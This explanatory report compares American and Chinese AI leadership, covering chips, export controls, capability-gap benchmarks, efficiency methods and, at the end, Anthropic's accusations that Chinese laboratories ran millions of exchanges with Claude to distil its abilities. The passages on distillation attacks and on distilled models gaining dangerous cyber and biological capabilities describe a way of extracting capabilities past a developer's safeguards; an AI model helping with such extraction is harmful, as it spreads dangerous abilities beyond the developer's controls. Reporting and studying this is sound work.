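# Talent, compute and deployment: how AI leadership is divided between the United States and China

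## What it means for a country to lead in AI

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build the most capable models and design the most sought-after chips. China generates more electricity, installs more factory robots and releases some of the strongest models that anyone can download. Whether either country "leads" depends on what is measured and on how a model, data centre or researcher is classified as American or Chinese. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says that the United States is ahead on most metrics, but warns that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

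### Models, chips and weights

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer runs text, images or other data through the model, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Thousands of chips repeat this process for weeks or months. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for users. Developers pay for training before the model has any customers, while the cost of inference grows with use.

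Both kinds of computation run on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. The processing power they supply is called compute. Designing these chips and manufacturing them are separate businesses. Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that most laboratories want, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only one company in the world, ASML of the Netherlands, builds these machines.

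Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to being given the recipe. The recipe comparison slightly overstates what many open models provide because, as Edelman noted, a developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data. The user then gets something closer to a finished sauce, which is ready to serve and easy to season but hard to make again from scratch.

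Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current example of an open-weight model. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July 2026, and Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, reported that developers may download, adapt and deploy it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so in practice running the model requires owning or renting many AI chips.

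### The main companies

On the American side, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes Claude. Google builds the Gemini models and designs some of its own chips. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains large models. Microsoft and Amazon matter most for the computing power they rent to others, including AI laboratories, through their clouds. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs an AI business and the very large Colossus data centres. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them.

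In China, the Hangzhou laboratory DeepSeek became famous abroad with its R1 model. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models and runs the country's largest cloud business. Moonshot AI develops Kimi. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao. Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, trains its own models. Huawei, which began in telecoms equipment, designs China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's chips.

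### Technology, inputs and use

Leading in AI can mean having the best technology. By this test, a country leads if its laboratories build the frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. The United States does, and at least one of its strongest Chinese competitors acknowledges its lead. When Moonshot AI launched K3, it wrote that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, then the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Edelman said the lead was three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom you ask.

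Leading in AI can also mean controlling what AI is made from. In a February paper on AI sovereignty, Brookings (2026) found choke points in minerals, energy, computing hardware, networks, data and models, with talent and governance affecting every layer. The two countries are strong in different layers. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* (October 2025) that Washington can cut China off from current chips, while China can make future chips much harder to build because it dominates the refining of gallium, germanium and other materials that chipmakers need.

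Leadership in AI may also refer to deployment, the use of AI by people, firms, governments and machines. Diffusion is the spread of that use through an economy over time. Leadership in invention and leadership in use coincide less often than one might expect. Edelman gives the example of 5G, the mobile network standard, which the United States rolled out widely while relying on hardware from elsewhere. Conversely, a laboratory could top every benchmark with a model that few businesses can afford to run.

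The three leads reinforce one another. Chips help train better models, better models attract paying users, and the revenue buys more chips. Use can also improve the technology directly. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, described on the same podcast how robots on a Chinese factory floor collect data that their makers use to train the next generation. But these links are weak, and open weights weaken them further, because a country can run a good model that it neither invented nor had the chips to train.

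### Whose AI is it?

Counting a country's models or chips requires a rule for deciding which ones belong to it. The headquarters rule assigns each one to the country where the responsible firm has its head office, the territory rule to the country where it is physically located, and the origin rule to the country where the people or parts came from. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from the University of Oxford and Aalto University, makes a similar distinction for cloud computing between the amount of compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors.

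Take a Chinese company that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

| Rule | What it looks at | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The company training the model | China |
| Territory | The data centre | Malaysia |
| Origin, by design | The chip's designer, Nvidia | United States |
| Origin, by manufacture | The chip's maker, TSMC | Taiwan |

Chinese companies have been unable to import advanced chips directly since 2022. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) described how they turned to South-east Asia to lease computing power from data centres where the same chips could legally operate. Renting abroad had become "a crucial workaround", according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026).

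Renting also makes the headquarters rule ambiguous, because the firm that owns the chips and the firm that uses them may come from different countries. Megaspeed International, which has its head office in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. The rule would classify its Malaysian chips as Singaporean based on their owner, but many of them as Chinese based on their user. A tally of Chinese compute that excludes rented chips will be too low, but one that includes them will count machines that a foreign government can switch off.

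Each rule suits a different question. Headquarters matter for control and profit because the company decides what the model is for and keeps the weights, and its home government can give it orders. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* cites two laws that give governments this power. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad.

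American export controls also depend on where a company has its headquarters. These rules require a government licence before certain chips, chipmaking tools or related technology go to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces them, first applied them to advanced chips on the basis of headquarters in November 2023. Exporters later asked whether the requirement still stood. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is in another country. This mattered because Chinese AI companies may already have acquired Nvidia's top chips through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia, as Quartz (2026) reported. A firm that only rents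 time on a chip is not a buyer, however, and BIS issued a separate rule on such remote access in November 2026.

A host government has its own power over the data centres on its territory, since it can tax them, inspect them or refuse them electricity. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) examines the idea that states can govern AI through the chips they host. On paper, Malaysia has a lot of this power. Its investment and trade minister, Johari Ghani, put the number of data centres there at 117 in November 2026, Mustaffa reported, and data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (38.9 billion Singapore dollars) of approved investment in the first nine months of the year, more than a third of the national total. Both American and Chinese technology giants are building there, Satariano and Wu (2026) reported in *O país improvável que virou um polo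 da corrida global da IA*, for the *New York Times*.

When the United States put Megaspeed and six related firms on its trade blacklist on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry directed that data-centre operators not host or serve any of them. Malaysia used its power over its own territory to apply another government's list. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues more generally that the location of infrastructure can overstate a country's control over it, because control also depends on ownership and supply chains.

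The origin of hardware determines which country can stop the next delivery, which gives the United States leverage over a Chinese tenant in a Malaysian data center. Talent can also be classified by origin. R1 is Chinese by staff as well as by head office. A Stanford analysis cited by Ostrovsky found that more than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work. American laboratories are harder to classify. Edelman called their technical staff "a relative United Nations", and many leading researchers from China end up working in the United States, so part of the American lead is Chinese by origin.

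The labels are ambiguous in the other direction too. If an American firm downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own servers in Virginia, this is American deployment by territory and by the user's headquarters, but a Chinese success abroad by the model's origin. Both countries could fairly count it as their own.

### Five dates

Most accounts of how the two countries reached this position rest on the same few events.

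- July 2017: China's State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: BIS imposed the first broad controls on sales to China of both advanced chips and the tools for making them.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, less than eight weeks after the controls, and set off a surge of public interest and investment in AI.
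- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1 on the 20th, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Industry watchers called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled Americans in 1957.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on the 16th and published the weights on the 27th.

### Is it a race?

The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI action plan "Winning the Race", and its officials still describe AI as a race. Chan and Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that the word oversimplifies, mainly because the two countries want different things. American laboratories are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Chan defined as AI that can do basically any cognitive task a human can. Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Chinese policy, which the government's AI Plus programme now carries forward, aims to get AI used in factories,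 schools, hospitals, drug discovery and public offices. Because their goals differ, neither country can be ahead of the other in a single race.

Froman also doubts that the race has a clear finish line. Nobody may be able to tell when a model has become AGI, and if both countries get there within six months of each other, it is unclear what the winner would gain from being first. Ryan Hass, who hosted the discussion, observed that the administration often invokes the race to explain its push for more energy production and lighter regulation. Edelman suspects that in Washington the race is largely an after-the-fact justification, but thinks the idea is more deeply held in Beijing. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that China is running a different race.

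Countries with different goals can still need the same chips, people and customers. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers as American restrictions tightened. The first reason Edelman gave for expecting the United States to stay at the frontier was its ability to attract foreign researchers. Companies in each country also use the other's models. American companies have told Edelman privately that they feel uneasy about Chinese open models but run them anyway, at about 5% of the cost of American ones, and Chan noted that plenty of Chinese developers love using Claude.

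The difference in goals is also less clear than the objection requires. It describes Chinese government policy better than the Chinese laboratories. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日*, the statement that accompanied the release of K3's weights, lists promoting AGI research as one of its purposes. Froman leaves open whether China concentrates on applications "by choice or by necessity". If it does so because Chinese firms cannot get enough chips to do otherwise, the separate course is partly a product of the rivalry.

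The objection therefore holds against the idea of a single race with one finish line, but not against the plainer claim that the two countries are competing. "Race" is a fair word where being a few months ahead would matter in itself. Chan, who dislikes the term, gave the clearest example: a Chinese laboratory that was first to reach the level of Mythos, a general-purpose Anthropic model with very strong cybersecurity abilities, could try its model on American cyber defences. Being first matters much less when putting AI into hospitals or factories, where a country that comes a year later with a cheaper system may well do better.

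## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The capability gap is how far the best Chinese AI model trails the best American one at a given date. Testers express it in points on a scale, or in months since the best American model was at the level the best Chinese model has just reached. The published gaps for the first half of 2026 are 2.7%, 8 points, 460 points, four months and eight months. These can all be correct because testers used three different scales and different rules for converting points into time.

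### Votes between two answers

Arena is a public website where users type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reported that in March 2026 the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7%.

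That percentage means very little, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Arena's operators could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction about who would win a vote, and the American lead would then be 1.6%. If they subtracted 1,000 points instead, it would be 8.4%. Only the difference of 39 points carries information. On the chess formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a lead of 39 points gives the American model this share of the votes:

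1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Ignoring ties, the American model would win about 56 of every 100 votes. Someone who compared the two models five times would have about a 40% chance of preferring the Chinese one at least three times.

Close Arena ratings do not show that Chinese and American models are almost equally capable. Both can handle most everyday requests, so many votes depend on tone, length or layout. Voters who miss a subtle error also give the stronger model no credit for avoiding it. The ratings are good evidence of what users like to read, but much weaker evidence of which model can finish a difficult job.

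### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

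Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The leading open models in that period were all Chinese (DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6), so this approximates the gap between the two countries.

The two parts of that result seem inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes about seven months.

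Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that one model has caught up with another. Because ECI scores have margins of error, its researchers recalculated the index many times on resampled test results. They treated an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this lenient rule, a model that is probably worse can count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher central score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

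The rest comes from progress arriving in jumps. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.0 in Epoch's data of September 2026. The top American score was 150.3 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro raised it again on 11 December. The error ranges of K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap, so a lenient judge could call them level.

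| Rule for catching up | Last date the frontier stood at K2.6's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| A near-tie with Gemini 3 Pro is enough | 10 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| K2.6 must have the higher score | 17 November 2025 | 5.1 months |
| Read the date from a straight trend line | End of August 2025 | 7.6 months |

The long lag matters more for judging how much work a Chinese laboratory still has to do, because it measures how much ordinary progress separates K2.6 from the frontier. The short lag measures how recently users had nothing clearly better than K2.6.

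Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag for 2026 is slightly above the three months that open models lagged on average between January 2023 and October 2025 under the lenient rule, although for part of that earlier period the best open models were Meta's and therefore American. The drop from Epoch's earlier figure of seven months therefore doesn't show that the gap has nearly halved.

### The odds of solving a task

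The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, borrows its method from school examinations. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave every model one number for ability and every task one number for difficulty. It then fitted these numbers so that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty)/400))

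This is the Arena formula, except that the model faces a task instead of a rival model. Gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, and gaining 200 points multiplies them by about three.

OpenAI and DeepSeek released GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro a day apart in April 2026. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14), or between about 11 and 18 times given the margins of error on the two scores. How much this raises the probability of success depends on how hard the task is.

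| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance of solving it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The two models are hard to tell apart on easy tasks, which helps explain why Arena votes split almost evenly despite such a large gap.

The gaps on single benchmarks look smaller than a factor of 14. On CAISI's cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71% of the time and V4 Pro 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times V4 Pro's. A benchmark includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither solves, which dilute the difference. CAISI's scale instead estimates the odds of success on one task of a given difficulty.

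In time, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind, at the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months, since they showed the model roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The choice of benchmarks accounts for the disagreement. In CAISI's tests V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on one of the two in natural science, and came within a point on the other. It fell well behind on three others:

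- cybersecurity tasks, 32% against 46%
- PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, 44% against 60%
- ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, 46% against 63%

CAISI had seen a similar pattern in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The model nearly matched GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%) but scored far lower on a cybersecurity benchmark (40% against 73.5%). A single ability score hides this unevenness and depends on how the fields are weighted. CAISI gives five fields equal weight, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so two of V4 Pro's weakest tests account for 40% of the total weight.

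Critics complain that CAISI relies partly on private tests. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions it used are not public either. DeepSeek cannot inspect the questions or rerun the tests, so it has to trust results from a US government agency.

The case for private tests is that published questions find their way into training data and developers tune their models to do well on them, so a high score may show familiarity with the test. To guard against bias, CAISI also fixed its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch AI likewise reports that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Another proposed explanation is distillation, which means training one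 model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Epoch's index, which does not depend on CAISI, also matches V4 Pro to GPT-5, with scores of 149.2 and 150.0. Because the two groups used different mixes of benchmarks, their agreement makes eight months a credible lag for V4 Pro, but it may be too high for China as a whole. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 1.8 points higher on Epoch's index. It was only five months behind if a Chinese model must outscore an American one to count as having caught up with it. This small difference in points amounts to more than three months because the frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025.

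CAISI's report also contains a comparison more favorable to DeepSeek. CAISI looked for an American model that performed at least comparably on public tests and did not cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It cost more to run than V4 Pro on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs, and it scored 749, slightly below V4 Pro, so the comparison showed no American lead at that price.

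### The Kimi K3 episode

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 came third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that K3 cost $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

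A day after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The trade newsletter Flanders-China put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks" in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot itself had acknowledged at the launch that K3 still trailed the two best American models.

K3's results varied widely by task. In a vote-based ranking of web-page code, it scored 1,679 against 1,631 for Fable 5, the first time a Chinese model had led that ranking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Under the usual rating formula, a lead of that size means K3 would win about 57% of votes between the two. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some American models solved nearly 90%.

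A week after K3's launch, the British and American governments' testing bodies jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It compared K3 with the most cyber-capable American models and with GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity a month earlier.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable American models |
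|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. These results were preliminary and covered a single field, and K3's overall cybersecurity score had an unusually wide margin of error because it was based on one benchmark. Even so, a difference of 0 against 20 is hard to attribute to chance and is incompatible with the claim that K3 had erased the American lead.

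Estimates of the overall gap at that time ranged from four to six months, and Epoch's later data fit the lower half. K3 scored 157.3. The first American model to pass that score was GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, a little over four months before K3 appeared. Measured against the trend line, K3 was about five months behind.

The headlines exaggerated a real change. K3 scored 6.3 points higher than K2.6, which was released less than three months earlier, while the frontier's pace was about 3.4 points over the same period. Axios had noted that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic might restore some of the American lead, but its argument that China had shown it could close the gap quickly has held up better than the headline.

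### The gap in December 2026

DeepSeek also gained ground over the summer. Its revised V4 Pro of 13 August scored 155.2 on Epoch's index, six points more than the April version, and was about six months behind the frontier. DeepSeek followed it in October with a newer model, V4.1-Flash-1017. On 23 October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 with three trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had passed DeepSeek's new model on the Artificial Analysis index.

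Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed only one American model at launch, by three points. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists scores of 55 for K3.1 Pro, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

That near-parity lasted about two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis scored it at 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, November 2026). By 4 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes (*Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

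Epoch's index showed the same American jump. In its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied. The trend Epoch fitted in September implied a frontier score of 168 by mid-November, with 174 at the upper edge of the expected range, so Fable 5.2 arrived about five months ahead of that trend. Kimi K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model in the September data, is nearly 17 points below Fable 5.2, but that difference overstates the current gap because K3.1 Pro has since replaced K3. A record score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models and four others real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

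K3.1 Pro looks much closer to the American frontier when the gap is measured in months rather than in points on the Artificial Analysis index. No American model scored above it until Opus 5.5 arrived in September, so by early December it trailed by at most about three months. Fable 5.2 made the gap in points several times larger overnight, but its release did not add to the lag in months, which grows only as time passes.

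Three months is probably too low an estimate of the gap in general ability. V4 Pro and K3 both looked closer to the frontier on tests their developers chose than in outside testing. K3.1 Pro also generated 150 million tokens to earn its score on the ten tests in the index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The 2026 results as a whole make a lag of three to eight months plausible, with Chinese models closest on web design and school-competition mathematics and furthest behind on cybersecurity and the hardest mathematics.

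These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true gap may be larger. Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too, so the effect on the gap depends on which side waits longer. If American laboratories hold back a new model for four months and Chinese ones for one, the public comparison understates the American lead by three months.

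Chinese models can also fall further behind in capability while their lag in months shrinks, because the frontier now advances faster. Before reasoning models, the frontier of Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year, or half a point a month, and it now rises by more than a point a month. A seven-month lag in 2023 therefore equalled about 3.5 points, while a four-month lag in 2026 equals about 4.7.

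## How Chinese laboratories stay close with less computing power

Chinese laboratories trail the American frontier by months while working with far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Three explanations are common, and all are true to some extent: Chinese engineers get more out of each chip, learn from what the leaders have already worked out, and train their models on the leaders' outputs. How much each contributes matters for policy, because American companies can try to block access to their models' outputs but cannot make Chinese engineers less efficient.

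### Running a small part of a large model

In an ordinary "dense" language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into many small networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. In each layer of the model:

1. A small network, the router, scores the experts for the token at hand.
2. The model runs only the experts with the highest scores.
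3. It combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

Kimi K3 runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to Moonshot AI. That is under 2% of the experts but 3.7% of the parameters (104 billion of 2.8 trillion), because some parts of the model run for every token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 3.1% of its parameters for each token (49 billion of 1.6 trillion).

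A standard rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 33 trillion training tokens for V4 Pro, so the saving works out as follows:

- V4 Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations
- a dense model of the same size: 6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10^26 operations

V4 Pro's mixture-of-experts design cuts computation 33-fold compared with a dense model of the same size, 1.6 trillion parameters. The saving is much smaller compared with a dense model of equal capability, which would need fewer parameters. If that model needed 200 billion, for example, the saving would be about fourfold. The design doesn't save memory, because the chips must hold all the experts in case the router picks them.

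### Fewer bits and cheaper attention

Low-precision arithmetic saves memory. K3's weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but they need only about 1.4 at the four bits Moonshot chose. Rounding a finished model this coarsely tends to damage it, so Moonshot and DeepSeek both round the weights during the later stages of training, which lets the model adjust to the errors. The saving in computation is smaller. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply a four-bit number by an eight-bit one no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers.

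A model uses attention to relate each token to earlier ones. Standard attention compares every new token with all previous tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. The model must also store a record of each earlier token in memory. DeepSeek's V4 models merge the records of neighbouring tokens, and some layers then use only the most relevant merged records. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much memory for these records.

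Moonshot took a different approach with K3. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that three of every four attention layers in the model keep a fixed-size memory and overwrite it as they process text. Only the remaining quarter need memory that grows with the length of the text. This is consistent with the memory saving of up to 75% that Moonshot measured in an earlier experimental model.

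These savings are small on short questions and grow with the length of the text. They help most with agents, which work through long tasks, and with the stage of training in which a model practises such tasks repeatedly.

The efficiency gains are well documented, and anyone with enough chips can download the models and check how they run. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the semiconductor analyst Brendan Burke, who says Chinese laboratories found more efficient methods because they had less compute, while American ones initially used more compute on an inefficient technique. But efficiency narrows the gap only while American laboratories are less efficient, and they can read the same papers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the American start-up Reflection AI built its first open-weight model, Beam,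 as a mixture of experts with 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters active.

Moonshot AI says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of compute as K2, which it released a year earlier. The figure includes improvements in the model's design, training methods and data. This is a large gain for one year, but the field as a whole seems to be improving faster.

### What a follower gains from the leader's work

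Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. V4 Pro's main training run took roughly 10^25, so those Claude models used at most about ten times as much training compute.

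Suppose that a leader trains a model today and a follower has one fifth of the leader's compute. The follower can match that model once methods are five times as efficient. At a sixfold annual gain, the wait in years, t, is:

6^t = 5, so t = ln 5 / ln 6 ≈ 0.90

The follower reaches the same level after about 11 months. If both sides also double their compute every year, the delay falls to about eight months, because the follower's compute grows in the meantime.

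| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Wait if compute stays constant | Wait if both sides double compute each year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 4.6 months | 3.3 months |
| One fifth | 10.8 months | 7.8 months |
| One tenth | 15.4 months | 11.1 months |

The measured lag of three to eight months is shorter than most of these waits. A follower with one fifth of the compute could trail by eight months without distillation, but not by only three. Something else must explain a shorter lag. Chinese laboratories may put a larger share of their compute into their best models, public tests may overstate those models' abilities, or distillation may be helping the laboratories catch up.

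The calculation also assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's. Closed American laboratories keep many of their methods secret, and if compute is constant, each month a follower spends rediscovering them adds a month to the wait. Chinese laboratories can learn from one another with much less delay because they publish so much. K3 uses a form of multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek devised. Both K3 and V4 use versions of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights that Keller Jordan and colleagues released openly in 2024.

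Followers should also need fewer experiments, because the leader has already found out which approaches fail. If so, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published before listing their shares in Hong Kong. MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai does not, and Epoch called the evidence inconclusive because the comparison covered only three companies.

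### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's outputs, goes back to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, according to Quanta Magazine. They wanted to compress a cumbersome group of models into one. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the new model can learn from those probabilities which wrong answers are nearly right. Companies still use this method on their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate V4 specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match them.

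A company that distils a rival's closed model usually gets only the text it produces. That text is enough to teach skills that are visible on the page, such as laying out a proof, structuring a program or calling software tools in the right order, but it teaches much less when the answer leaves out the work. If a model finds a software flaw after hundreds of failed attempts and outputs only the result, an imitator learns little about how to search. A model's reasoning trace, the written working before its answer, is therefore more useful to a distiller than the answer itself.

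A student model also cannot learn from answers that its teacher model does not produce. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as an explanation for K3's weak results in the joint British and American cybersecurity tests, since Anthropic's filters block advanced cybersecurity requests.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also far behind in cybersecurity in April, and Interconnects had judged in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's then-known use of Claude would have a negligible effect on V4. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also reports the opposite pattern in the company's own experiments, where distilled models gained dangerous cyber and biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects.

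### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of its terms, to improve their own models. By September it was accusing seven Chinese companies and reporting much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
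|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

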